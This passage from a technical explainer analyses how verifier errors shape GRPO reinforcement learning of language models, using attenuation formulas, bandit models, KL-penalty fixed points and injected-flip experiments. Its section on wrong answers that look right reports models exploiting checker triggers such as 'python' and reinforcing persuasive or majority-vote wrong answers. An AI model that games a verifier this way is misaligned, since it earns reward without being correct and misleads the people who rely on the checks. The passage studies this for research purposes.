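| Pass rate p | Share of average update kept | Mixed groups, clean | Mixed groups, noisy | Groups needed relative to clean | 1/a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 99% | 99% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
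| 0.1 | 0.74 | 57% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 8% | 60% | 15.5 | 15.2 |

The last two columns are nearly equal. On very hard prompts, a small group loses less of its average update than a large one, but it gains so many updates from all-wrong groups that the number of samples needed is about the same.

These figures are based on the assumption that the completions' gradients point in unrelated directions, so their errors add like independent noise. Completions for the same prompt often share text and reasoning, so the actual harm from flips depends on how much the gradients overlap.

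### One flip shared by the whole group

Errors can also flip every reward in a group at once. Plesner and colleagues analyzed this kind of noise and trained most of their models with it. The example group then gets either its clean advantages or their negatives, −1.73 and 0.58, and the average is 1 − 2e times the clean advantages.

The pair argument from the proof gives the same answer. With probability 1 − e, the chosen correct completion passes and the wrong one fails, and with probability e the opposite happens. The standard deviation is the same in both cases.

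With a 10% flip rate, the two kinds of noise compare as follows:

| | Independent flips | One shared flip |
|---|---|---|
| Expected advantages in the example group | 1.35 and −0.45 | 1.39 and −0.46 |
| Combined advantage of its two correct completions is negative | 0.5% of draws | 10% of draws |
| Eight wrong completions produce an update | 57% of draws | never |

A shared flip cannot create a signal in a uniform group, since eight fails become eight passes and every advantage remains zero.

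Plesner and colleagues note two exceptions to this algebra. In their coding tasks, an answer without a code block kept a penalty of −0.25 regardless of the verifier's output, so a flip did not exactly negate the advantages in groups containing such answers. Even at a 50% flip rate, the penalty still favored answers with code. Clipping also breaks the symmetry, because its upper limit applies to positive advantages and its lower limit to negative ones. Once a token's probability has moved outside the limits, the clean and reversed objectives no longer cancel at e = 0.5, and the remainder pulls the probability back toward the permitted range.

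Sakib proves that shared errors do not always make updates less noisy. Sakib considers a verifier that fails some correct completions and never passes wrong ones, with advantages that subtract the group mean and do not divide by the standard deviation. In this setting, sharing the error across the group lowers the variance of the gradient only if the clean group gradient is small compared with the spread of the successful completions' individual gradients. If all the individual gradients are perpendicular and equally long, sharing the error lowers the variance whenever at least two completions succeed.

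Sakib's counterexample is a policy with one parameter and two possible actions, one of them correct, each chosen half the time. With eight samples and a 10% error rate, sharing the error reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9% but makes the gradient variance 2.2 times as large. This happens because all the gradients lie along one line, so a shared error erases an entire update, whereas independent errors would only weaken it. Sakib found the opposite effect in an actual model with 2 billion parameters, where sharing the verifier's errors lowered the gradient variance by 21 to 30% at eight checkpoints.

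Verifiers in practice probably fall between the two extremes. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group, using 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to math problems. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight verdicts with that correlation provide as much information about the error rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent verdicts.

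That figure does not by itself contradict the proof's assumptions, because Xin pooled prompts of different difficulty. If the verifier errs often on some prompts and seldom on others, errors will appear correlated across the whole dataset even if they are independent within each group. The proof allows this because it requires constant error rates only within a group. Xin's breakdown by answer format suggests that difficulty may not fully explain the correlation, which was close to zero for answers with units attached, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A checker that cannot parse a square root is likely to reject every correct completion that writes the answer that way. If a group has no other correct completions, it then produces no update.

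## Unequal error rates and errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers seldom have equal false-positive and false-negative rates. The finite-group proof above shows that GRPO's average push keeps its direction even when the rates differ, as long as both are constant within a prompt and the discrimination J is positive.

At J = 0 the average push is zero, although each mixed group still produces an update in a random direction. When J is negative, the push reverses. For example, with p = 0.25, an FPR of 60% and an FNR of 50%, J is −0.1, and the average advantage is −0.15 for a correct completion and +0.05 for a wrong one. Rad and colleagues call the three regimes learning, neutral drift and anti-learning. Their training runs, covered later, changed direction near J = 0.

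Either error rate can exceed one half if the other is low enough. A verifier that fails 70% of correct completions but never passes a wrong one has J = 0.3, and at p = 0.25 a correct completion still gets an average advantage of +0.85.

### Equal J, unequal attenuation

Two verifiers with the same J can shrink the advantages by very different amounts. In a large group the attenuation factor is

a = J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)), with q = FPR + J·p

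The numerator depends on the error rates only through J. The denominator also depends on the FPR, which moves the observed pass rate q. With J fixed at 0.7, the factor is:

| Errors | p = 0.05 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives only (FNR 30%) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Symmetric flips (15% each) | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
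| False positives only (FPR 30%) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

At p = 0.05 the clean standard deviation is 0.22. False negatives remove some of the few passes, which lowers q to 3.5% and the standard deviation to 0.18. GRPO then divides by less than the clean value, which makes up for part of the loss from J. False positives raise q to 33.5% and the standard deviation to 0.47, so GRPO divides by more than twice the clean value. At p = 0.95 the effects of the two error types are swapped, because fails are now rare and false negatives add many of them.

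The reason is clearest at extreme pass rates. Rad and colleagues note that the noisy standard deviation approaches √(FPR(1 − FPR)) when nearly every completion is wrong and √(FNR(1 − FNR)) when nearly every completion is correct. So on a hard prompt, only false positives keep the divisor large. As p falls to zero, a approaches √J (0.84 here) if there are only false negatives, but it approaches zero with any constant FPR above zero.

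For hard prompts, this makes false positives far more damaging than false negatives. At p = 0.05, an FPR of 2.2% weakens the advantages as much as an FNR of 30%. Verifiers with similar J can therefore weaken the advantages by very different amounts. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based math checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so its J is about 0.90. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured verifiers whose rejections are mostly right but whose passes often are not, and found that public tests for code caught 82 to 91% of wrong programs. At the upper end, if the tests reject no correct programs, J is 0.91. If both verifiers' error rates are constant, the math checker keeps 94% of the clean advantage at p = 0.05 and the code tests keep 58%. At p = 0.95, the math checker keeps 55% and the code tests keep 95%.

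Small groups narrow the gap between the error types without changing their order. In groups of eight at p = 0.05 and J = 0.7, the average update keeps 71% of its clean size with false negatives only, 60% with symmetric flips and 55% with false positives only. The three cases differ more in random error. A group of eight wrong completions never produces an update if the verifier makes only false negatives. It produces one 73% of the time with 15% symmetric flips and 94% with false positives only, at a 30% rate.

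This fits the training results covered later, in which Rad and colleagues and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) both found false positives more harmful than false negatives at equal J. It also suggests a limit to that finding, since false negatives should be more harmful when a model already solves most of its prompts. Dr. GRPO doesn't have this asymmetry because its attenuation equals J.

### Error rates that differ between prompts

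Error rates usually depend on the question. Xin compared checkers with human judgments on a sample chosen to include cases where the checkers disagreed. Exact string matching agreed with the humans on 60% of answers with units attached and 94% of answers with trailing whitespace. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both solvers and judges, where the judges did not see the reference solution. The judges recognized correct answers less often as problems got harder, but how well they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. In the extremes that Gupta and Joshi quote from that work, judges rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

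GRPO normalizes each prompt's group separately, so the results above apply prompt by prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues write the two error rates as functions of the prompt and assume that J is positive for every prompt. Each prompt's update then keeps its direction, but its weight in the batch, J divided by the noisy standard deviation, depends on the error rates for that prompt. For example, two prompts with p = 0.05 would each have a weight of 4.6 if all verdicts were correct. If J is 0.7 for both, but one has only false negatives and the other only false positives, their weights fall to 3.8 and 1.5, respectively.

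Even when all prompts have the same pair of error rates, training can favor easy or hard prompts. With a 30% FPR and no false negatives, the weight is about 1.5 for prompts with p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, and 3.8 for a prompt with p = 0.95. With a 30% false negative rate and no false positives, J is the same, but the prompt with p = 0.05 has a weight of 3.8 and the other two have about 1.5.

When a prompt has negative J, its own groups push the model toward wrong answers on it, whatever the average J over prompts. Suppose that both error rates are 10% on nine prompts in ten, and that on the tenth the FPR is 70% and the FNR 60%. If the model solves each prompt half the time, pooling the verdicts gives an FPR of 16%, an FNR of 15% and a J of 0.69. But the tenth prompt has J = −0.3 and a weight of −0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. Its pass rate may still rise, because all prompts share the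 same parameters and learning on the others can carry over.

Majority voting produces such prompts in practice. In test-time reinforcement learning, a method for training on problems without known answers, a completion passes if it matches the most common answer in its group. If that answer is wrong, every correct completion fails, so the FNR is 1 and J equals minus the FPR.

Most verdicts can be correct even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose 5% of a large group is correct, 10% gives the same wrong answer, and the other 85% gives scattered wrong answers. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer but correctly rejects the scattered ones, so only 15% of the verdicts are mistaken. But the repeated wrong answer gets an advantage of 3.0, while the correct answer gets −0.33. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one training run, 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of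 the verdicts were.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems got worse and 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while average accuracy held or rose. The contrast was sharpest for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where 53.8% of problems got worse while average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Most of the gain came from problems the model could already solve. Negative J may not explain every loss, since Lin and colleagues suspect that training on hard problems also made performance worse on easier ones.

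### When some wrong answers look right

So far, we have assumed that every wrong completion of a prompt has the same chance of passing, but many verifiers don't work that way. For example, Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if a code test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time, so the error never averages out. Some wrong answers therefore always pass, while others never do.

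The expected advantage of any kind of completion is easy to write down. If completions of that kind pass with probability v, then in a large group

E[A | kind] = (v − q) / √(q(1 − q))

GRPO reinforces a kind of completion whenever it passes more often than the group average, q, whether or not it is correct. With constant error rates and positive J, this is harmless because the FPR is always below q and the pass probability of correct completions is always above it. When error rates depend on the answer, a particular kind of wrong answer can pass more often than q and be reinforced.

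For example, suppose 30% of a prompt's completions are correct, 60% are ordinary wrong answers, and 10% are persuasive wrong answers. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct completions, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of the persuasive wrong ones. The observed pass rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.425, and the standard deviation of the observed reward is 0.494.

| Kind | Share | Chance of passing | Expected advantage | Clean advantage | Ratio |
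|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary wrong | 60% | 0.10 | −0.66 | −0.65 | 1.00 |
| Persuasive wrong | 10% | 0.95 | 1.06 | −0.65 | −1.62 |

This verifier fails 10% of correct completions and passes 22% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.68, a decent score by this usual summary measure. Wrong completions average −0.41, which is 63% of the clean value, as the attenuation formula predicts. But that average combines a full penalty for ordinary mistakes with the largest reward in the group for persuasive ones.

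No constant rescaling can describe this, because the two kinds of wrong answer have the same clean advantage but noisy advantages of opposite sign. Linear correction also fails, because scaling by a positive constant and shifting preserves the ranking, and persuasive wrong answers already have the highest expected reward. With the average rates, (reward − FPR) / J has an expected value of 1.00 for a correct completion, −0.18 for an ordinary wrong one and 1.07 for a persuasive wrong one.

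### Error rates that drift as the model changes

In the same example, J can change while the verifier stays fixed, because the FPR is an average over the wrong completions the model currently writes, and training changes that mixture. Suppose each kind's share grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its expected advantage. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which Rad and colleagues use as a general model of group normalization. A kind with pass probability v then has a share proportional to its starting share times exp(v·s), where s measures accumulated training.

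| Stage | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Persuasive wrong | Observed pass rate | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (s = 0) | 30% | 60% | 10% | 42.5% | 22% | 0.68 |
| s = 2 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 73% | 51% | 0.39 |
| s = 5.4 | 68% | 2% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |
| s = 22 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 92.5% | 95% | −0.05 |

The observed pass rate rises throughout training, even after the correct share starts to fall. Early on, training mostly removes ordinary mistakes, and the correct share more than doubles. Persuasive answers make up a growing fraction of the wrong answers that remain. When they outnumber ordinary mistakes 16 to 1, J reaches zero and the correct share peaks at 68%. It then declines slowly, because persuasive answers pass only slightly more often than correct ones.

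Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this pattern for an actual parameterized model, in which changing one kind of answer also affects the others. They assume a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, so J cannot be negative. Let h be the share of passing answers that are wrong, and let g_C, g_W and g_N be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. On the average update, h grows exactly when

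(g_W − g_C)·(g_C − g_N) + h·|g_W − g_C|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay fixed, so accepted errors can increase faster as they become more common. The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative and stop the growth. If h rises fast enough relative to the pass rate, correctness falls while reward rises, even though J is positive. The sign-of-J condition therefore depends on all wrong answers having the same chance of passing.

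Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not enough to detect the problem, because a verifier that accepts only correct answers and one that accepts some wrong ones can return the same verdicts on the same completions. Distinguishing them requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of some passing answers.

Controlled experiments have found fast drift in some cases and none in others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to a correct checker. Random false positives at a rate of 50% lowered the final accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters from 85.6% to 82.2%. Passing every completion that contained the word "Certainly" lowered it to 64.3%, and doing the same for "python" lowered it to 0.6%. In the "python" case, the model learned to write Python-like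 code followed by an arbitrary number. When the checker instead accepted approximately correct answers, the FPR climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, after which almost every completion passed and groups carried little information.

Egashira and colleagues predict which trigger phrases do damage from each phrase's conditional advantage, the average clean advantage of the completions that contain it. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial completions, and training with it as the trigger ended at a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in 5.9% of initial completions, and training ended at 0.89, about the same as with a correct checker. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, which tend to appear in correct completions, produced plateaus.

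Making the trigger unreliable helped, as the formula for expected advantages would suggest. When "python" produced a false pass only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. At 80%, the Qwen run first moved toward collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. A plausible reason is that once most completions contain the trigger, the observed pass rate approaches 80%, and only correct answers, which always pass, still have an expected reward above that rate.

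The false negative rate (FNR) can fall during training. Egashira and colleagues also rejected every correct answer written in English, which put the initial FNR close to 1. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the FNR fell, and accuracy then improved. The model could avoid these false negatives by changing its wording, whereas avoiding a false positive means giving up a reward.

Zhang found almost no drift with ordinary test suites. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred generated ones. Under the original tests, 8.8% of completions passed but failed the larger suite, and an audit classified about half of these as truly wrong. Their frequency did not grow over 400 steps, and the two versions of the model finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other on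 unseen tasks. In the three-kind example, persuasive answers gained on correct ones because they passed more often. Here, wrong programs that the original tests miss pass exactly as often as correct ones, so they receive the same advantage. The wrong programs also shared no trigger that the model could learn, and all 55 in the largest category were different. Two other small models also showed no growth, but the result covers only small models and short tasks.

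A more capable model can also raise a verifier's error rate by making mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that judges caught far fewer errors from strong solvers than from weak ones. In the figures Gupta and Joshi quote, judges rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak solvers but only 17% from strong ones. A 17% rejection rate means an FPR of 83%, so J is positive only if the judge passes more than 83% of correct answers. However, Zhou and colleagues compared different fixed models and did not follow one model through training.

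With majority voting, the model's own answers determine the verdicts, so the drift can reinforce itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer earns reward, becomes more common, and wins later votes by a larger margin. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily during such a run before the model's performance collapsed. Masking the wrong majority answers kept training stable.

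## From advantages to the trained model: speed and final accuracy

Smaller average advantages might only slow training, or they might also lower the model's final accuracy. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes only the speed of training, while El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it lowers the final accuracy. The two results are compatible because the first applies to training without a KL penalty and the second to training with a KL penalty of fixed strength. Both assume that the chance of a reward error depends only on the prompt and on whether the completion is correct.

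### Completions as arms of a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines (the arms) and learns from the payouts which ones to favor. Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a small bandit. A model can answer a prompt with an enormous number of texts, but these fall into a limited number of solution approaches. Each approach is an arm, either correct or wrong, and sampling a completion means pulling one.

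The simplest version has one correct arm and one wrong arm. Its only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The effect of an average update follows in three steps, with σ = √(q(1 − q)) for the noisy standard deviation:

1. The average update is J/σ times the gradient of the pass rate, as derived earlier.
2. The gradient of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), so one update with step size η raises the log-odds by η · (J/σ) · p(1 − p).
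3. A small change in the log-odds changes the pass rate by p(1 − p) times as much.

The share of wrong answers, 1 − p, therefore changes at the rate

d(1 − p)/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where t counts updates. The pass rate moves fastest when the model solves the prompt half the time and slows to a crawl near 0 and 1. Symmetric flips leave the fastest point at one half but reduce the top speed by a factor of 1 − 2e.

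With several correct and several wrong arms, the right-hand side gains a factor that depends on how concentrated probability is within each group. The most common correct arm gradually displaces the other correct arms, while probability spreads more evenly across the wrong ones. All these changes share the factor J/σ, so noise affects when the model reaches each state but not the sequence of states.

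This leads to the conclusion that noise affects the "rate" and not the "fate" of training. If J is positive and there is no KL penalty, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero from any starting point except p = 0. At p = 0, the model never solves the prompt, so it has no correct completion to reinforce, with or without noise.

The equation describes the average path on one prompt, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If it cannot solve every prompt, noise can change the endpoint even without a penalty. Davis and Recht's result implies that, with large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the sum of 2·arcsin(√q) over prompts. Suppose a model could raise one prompt from 90% to 99% or another from 50% to 65%, but not both. With correct verdicts, the first choice adds 0.44 to the sum and the second adds 0.30. With 10% flips, the first adds 0.21 and the second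 adds 0.24. In this example, noise favors the choice that raises average accuracy more.

### How much longer training takes

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path. Their own equation gives a different answer. Dividing the noisy speed by the clean speed at the same pass rate leaves

J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ,

which is the attenuation factor a, and under symmetric flips a equals J only at p = 0.5. With 25% flips (J = 0.5), training runs at half speed when p = 0.5, a third when p = 0.9 and a ninth when p = 0.99.

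Adding up the time spent at each pass rate gives the total slowdown. With x = (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)), the equation integrates to

time = (2/(ηJ)) · ∫ √(1 + e(1 − e)x²) dx.

Without flips the square root is 1, and the time is simply 2/η times the change in x. With flips the root exceeds 1 everywhere except at p = 0.5, so the slowdown is always more than 1/J:

| Change in pass rate | Clean time, in units of 1/η | Slowdown with 10% flips | Slowdown with 25% flips |
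|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 19.7 | 2.3× | 4.9× |
| 20% to 50% | 3.0 | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 20% to 90% | 8.3 | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| 20% to 95% | 11.3 | 1.5× | 2.6× |
| 20% to 99% | 22.7 | 2.2× | 4.5× |

Doubling the training steps is thus a reasonable estimate for a prompt whose pass rate starts at 20% and needs to reach 90%. That estimate is far too low for the last few percent, or for a prompt that the model rarely solves at the start.

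### What a fixed budget leaves behind

The final stretch depends on whether the verifier makes false negatives. Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong answers shrinks late in training when J is positive:

- with false negatives: 1 − p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (ηJt)
- without false negatives: 1 − p ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)

Halving the remaining errors takes 41% more total training under the second law, which applies without false negatives, and 100% more under the first, which applies with them. Reducing the errors tenfold takes about 3 times as much total training under the second law and 10 times as much under the first.

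The difference comes from the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by when it computes advantages. As the model nears perfect accuracy, the standard deviation shrinks toward zero if there are no false negatives, but approaches √(FNR(1 − FNR)) if there are. False negatives therefore give the remaining wrong answers much less weight.

Two runs can therefore have the same eventual limit and still differ whenever training stops. The next table starts both runs at a pass rate of 20% and stops the noisy run when the clean one reaches a given accuracy:

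| Clean run has reached | Run with 10% flips | Run with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

At later stopping points, the accuracy gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio of error rates is larger. With 25% flips, the noisy run makes 5 times as many errors as the noise-free run at the first stopping point and 17 times as many at the last.

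Rad and colleagues found experimentally that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, and they cite the two laws as support. But the laws imply the opposite, since only false negatives slow the final approach. The finding fits early training better. Their model began at about 13% accuracy, and at p = 0.13 with J = 0.3, a is 0.52 if all errors are false negatives and 0.23 if all are false positives.

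The laws also assume very large groups. In a group of G completions, the average weight that GRPO gives a prompt levels off at √(G − 1) as p approaches 1, because nearly every group is uniform and contributes nothing. Once the share of wrong answers is well below 1/G, even a clean run follows a 1/t law, so the slowdown from flips approaches a constant instead of growing without limit. In groups of eight, 25% flips slow training by a factor of 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 2.6 near the extremes, so doubling the steps at J = 0.5 is roughly right for groups of this size. In groups of 64, the same flip rate slows the last stretch of training nearly sevenfold.

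Training runs cannot easily show what happens in the limit. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps and say they are agnostic about the asymptote. Plesner and colleagues also say their finite training curves do not establish it.

### A fixed KL penalty lowers the endpoint

A KL penalty changes where training stops. The reward term pushes the pass rate up, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference model's, and the model settles where the two balance. Flips weaken the reward term but not the penalty.

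El Mansouri and colleagues make this precise by extending a recursion that Mroueh derived for correct rewards. They assume that each round of training finds the exact policy that maximizes the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. That policy takes the reference model's probability for each completion and multiplies it by exp(A/β), with A for the expected advantage, then rescales the results to sum to one. Comparing the total probability of correct and wrong completions gives

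new log-odds = reference log-odds + J / (β · √(q(1 − q))),

where q comes from the current pass rate. Written for the pass rate itself, with p_ref for the reference model's:

p_new = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−J / (β√(q(1 − q)))))

(A tiny constant under the square root prevents division by zero.)

When p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, (1 − p_ref)/p_ref is 4. With correct verdicts, √(q(1 − q)) is 0.4 in the first round and exp(−2.5) is 0.082. The pass rate therefore rises to 1/(1 + 4 × 0.082) = 0.75, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 in the next two rounds and settles at 0.68. With 10% flips, q starts at 0.26 and the exponent is −0.8/0.439 = −1.82. The pass rate is 0.61 after the first round and 0.56 after the second, and it settles at 0.55, so more training does not close the gap between the two cases.

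The general proof compares the noisy and clean recursions. At any pass rate, noise multiplies the reward term by a, which is less than 1, so the noisy recursion always gives a lower next value. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that its fixed point is strictly lower, but that step requires each recursion to have only one fixed point. In the example above, the clean recursion has a second stable fixed point close to p = 1, although a run starting at 0.2 never reaches it. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the pass rate stays above the reference in every round, so training with noise still helps. The pass rate can still drop between rounds, as it does in the fall from 0.61 to 0.56.

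For a single prompt, flips have the same effect on the fixed point as a stronger penalty. Writing J/√(q(1 − q)) as a/√(p(1 − p)) turns the noisy fixed-point condition into the clean one with β replaced by β/a. At p = 0.55 with 10% flips, a is 0.80, so the noisy run with β = 1 settles where a clean run with β = 1.25 would. Lowering β to 0.78 would bring the noisy run back to 0.68. Because a varies between prompts, no single β would restore the clean fixed point for all of them.

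How much accuracy is at stake depends heavily on β. The recursion settles at these pass rates when p_ref = 0.2 and training starts from the reference model:

| Flip rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The last column uses the penalty from the original GRPO experiments. The noisy fixed point is still lower there, as the theorem requires, but the difference is far too small to measure. With a penalty that weak, the number of training steps is likely to matter more than the fixed point.

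However, the recursion may understate how much the penalty lowers final accuracy. Its ideal policy raises the probability of all correct completions in the same proportion, which reaches a given pass rate with the smallest possible KL divergence. In the bandit model, GRPO instead concentrates on one correct approach. Rad and colleagues split the KL divergence into one part for the balance between correct and wrong answers, one for the mix among correct answers, and one for the mix among wrong answers. If eight equally common correct approaches collapse into one, the part for the mix among correct answers alone lowers the equilibrium log-odds by log 8, or about 2.1.

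Their analysis of the penalty otherwise agrees with the theorem. For any positive β, they find a single stable equilibrium between 0 and 1. It is above the reference pass rate if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and below it if J is negative. As β shrinks to zero with J positive, the equilibrium approaches perfect accuracy, which matches the result without a penalty. When J is negative, the penalty keeps accuracy from falling to zero.

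The two papers' values of β are not comparable, because Rad and colleagues apply the reward to the log-odds but the penalty directly to the probabilities. This leaves an extra factor of p(1 − p) in their reward term. When one optimizer follows the gradient of the sum of the reward and penalty, both act through the log-odds, so the factor cancels and the balance point is the one in the recursion.

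### Clipping

Clipping adds another term that does not shrink with the signal. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and let D(ρ) be the distance by which ρ lies outside the permitted range. Plesner and colleagues show that if one random decision flips all the verdicts in a group, the expected clipped objective for a token is

(1 − 2e) · (clean objective) − e · |A| · D(ρ),

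where A is the clean advantage. With 10% flips the two coefficients are 0.8 and 0.1, and with 40% flips they are 0.2 and 0.4.

The second term, which remains at e = 0.5, pulls token probabilities back toward the permitted range. Once the probability of a token in a correct completion has risen past the upper limit, a correct verdict no longer raises it, but a flipped verdict still lowers it at full strength.

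The same algebra covers independent flips if we replace e · |A| with the average size of the wrong-signed advantages, and the first term with the clipped objective at the expected noisy advantage. At p = 0.25 with 10% flips in a large group, a correct completion has an extra coefficient of 0.07 and an expected advantage of 1.31. For a wrong completion, the values are 0.15 and −0.44. With 30% flips, the extra coefficient for a wrong completion is 0.37, which exceeds the size of its expected advantage, 0.20.

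These clipping effects matter only for tokens whose ρ is outside the range, and ρ starts at 1 for every new batch. Rad and colleagues prove that when steps are small compared with the clipping limits, clipping does not affect the leading term in their equation. Several updates on the same batch can move ρ further from 1. Plesner and colleagues collected 768 completions at a time and used 96 per update, for eight updates per batch. Later updates also start from a model already changed by reward errors in earlier ones, so the expected objective at a fixed model does not fully describe them.

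### Adam and weight decay

Most training programs adjust the gradient before applying it. Adam, the optimizer in Plesner and colleagues' runs, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by 0.8 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 0.8, so the step doesn't change. Adam would therefore undo the attenuation, at least in Dr. GRPO, where every prompt's average gradient shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 2e, if the flips had no other effect on the gradients.

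Flips shrink only the average gradient, though, and the running average of squares in Adam's denominator also includes random error. Suppose flips reduce the average gradient for some parameter by 20%. If that average was originally three times as large as the random error, the useful part of Adam's step keeps 97% of its size, because the denominator shrinks almost as much as the numerator. If the random error was instead three times as large as the average gradient, the denominator hardly changes and the useful part keeps only 81%. Adam therefore compensates well only when batches are large enough to average out most of the random error.

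GRPO's normalization makes the problem worse for small batches. It keeps the overall size of a mixed group's advantages fixed, which leaves little shrinkage for Adam to correct. Adam also rescales only the combined gradient, so it cannot restore the balance between prompts or between the reward and the KL penalty. The point where reward and penalty cancel therefore stays where the noise has moved it.

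Plesner and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a weaker expected gradient weakens the parameter update by the same proportion. They also point to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step regardless of the rewards and so, like the KL penalty, has relatively more influence when the useful steps get smaller. The effect must have been slight in their runs, because weight decay in its usual form would shrink the parameters by only about 0.02% over about 2,000 updates with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth.

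## Experiments that inject flips into a correct verifier

Several groups have tested the theory by taking a verifier that is nearly always right, inverting some of its verdicts during training, and scoring the trained model with the original verifier. They set the error rates and compare the result with a model trained without flips to find the effect of the noise. A convenient measure is the share of the clean gain that a noisy run keeps, which is the noisy run's improvement over the untrained model divided by the improvement of the run with correct verdicts.

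### Independent flips on grade-school math

Hou trained OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training lasted 80 steps, each with 32 questions and eight completions per question. On 1,319 test questions, the untrained model scored 18.3% and the model trained with correct verdicts scored 44.4%. Two runs with 10% flips scored 42.1% and 45.9%, so their gains over the untrained model were 91% and 106% of the gain with correct verdicts.

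Hou trained only one model with correct verdicts in this comparison, so luck may account for much of the difference. In a longer experiment, two clean runs that differed only in their random seed finished 3.3 points apart. If the clean run here had scored 3 points higher, the two noisy runs would have kept 82% and 95% of the gain.

An infrastructure failure kept Hou from scoring the runs with 30% flips on the test questions, so Hou compared them after 60 steps on 1,024 other questions, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. The untrained model scored 42.3%, the clean run 51.7%, and a run with 10% flips 51.6%. The two runs with 30% flips scored 48.1% and 50.1%, so they achieved 61% and 83% of the clean run's gain over the untrained model. That gain is only 9.4 points, so a one-point change in either run's score would change its share by about 11 percentage points.

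Attenuation explains the result at 10% as well as Hou's claim that normalization cancels the factor 1 − 2e, though Hou takes the result as support for that claim. In groups of eight, with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.5, 10% flips reduce the average update to 76 to 80% of its clean size, so 80 noisy steps are equivalent to a little over 60 clean ones. Hou's clean run gained only one point between steps 60 and 80, so the expected loss is about a point, well within the variation between seeds. The larger loss at 30% also fits both explanations.

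The flips in this experiment are not quite independent. A hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number, determines each flip from the seed, the flip rate, the response and the reference answer. If the model repeats a flipped response word for word on the same question, the reward is flipped again. This probably mattered little, since responses averaged more than 100 tokens and most questions came up at most once in 80 steps.

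### The same noise in training and in selection

A verifier can also choose among several answers after training. Hou had the untrained model write 32 answers to each of 512 questions and used the verifier to pick one per question. A single answer was correct 20.9% of the time.

| Flip rate | Accuracy of best of 32 | Share of selection gain kept | Share of training gain kept |
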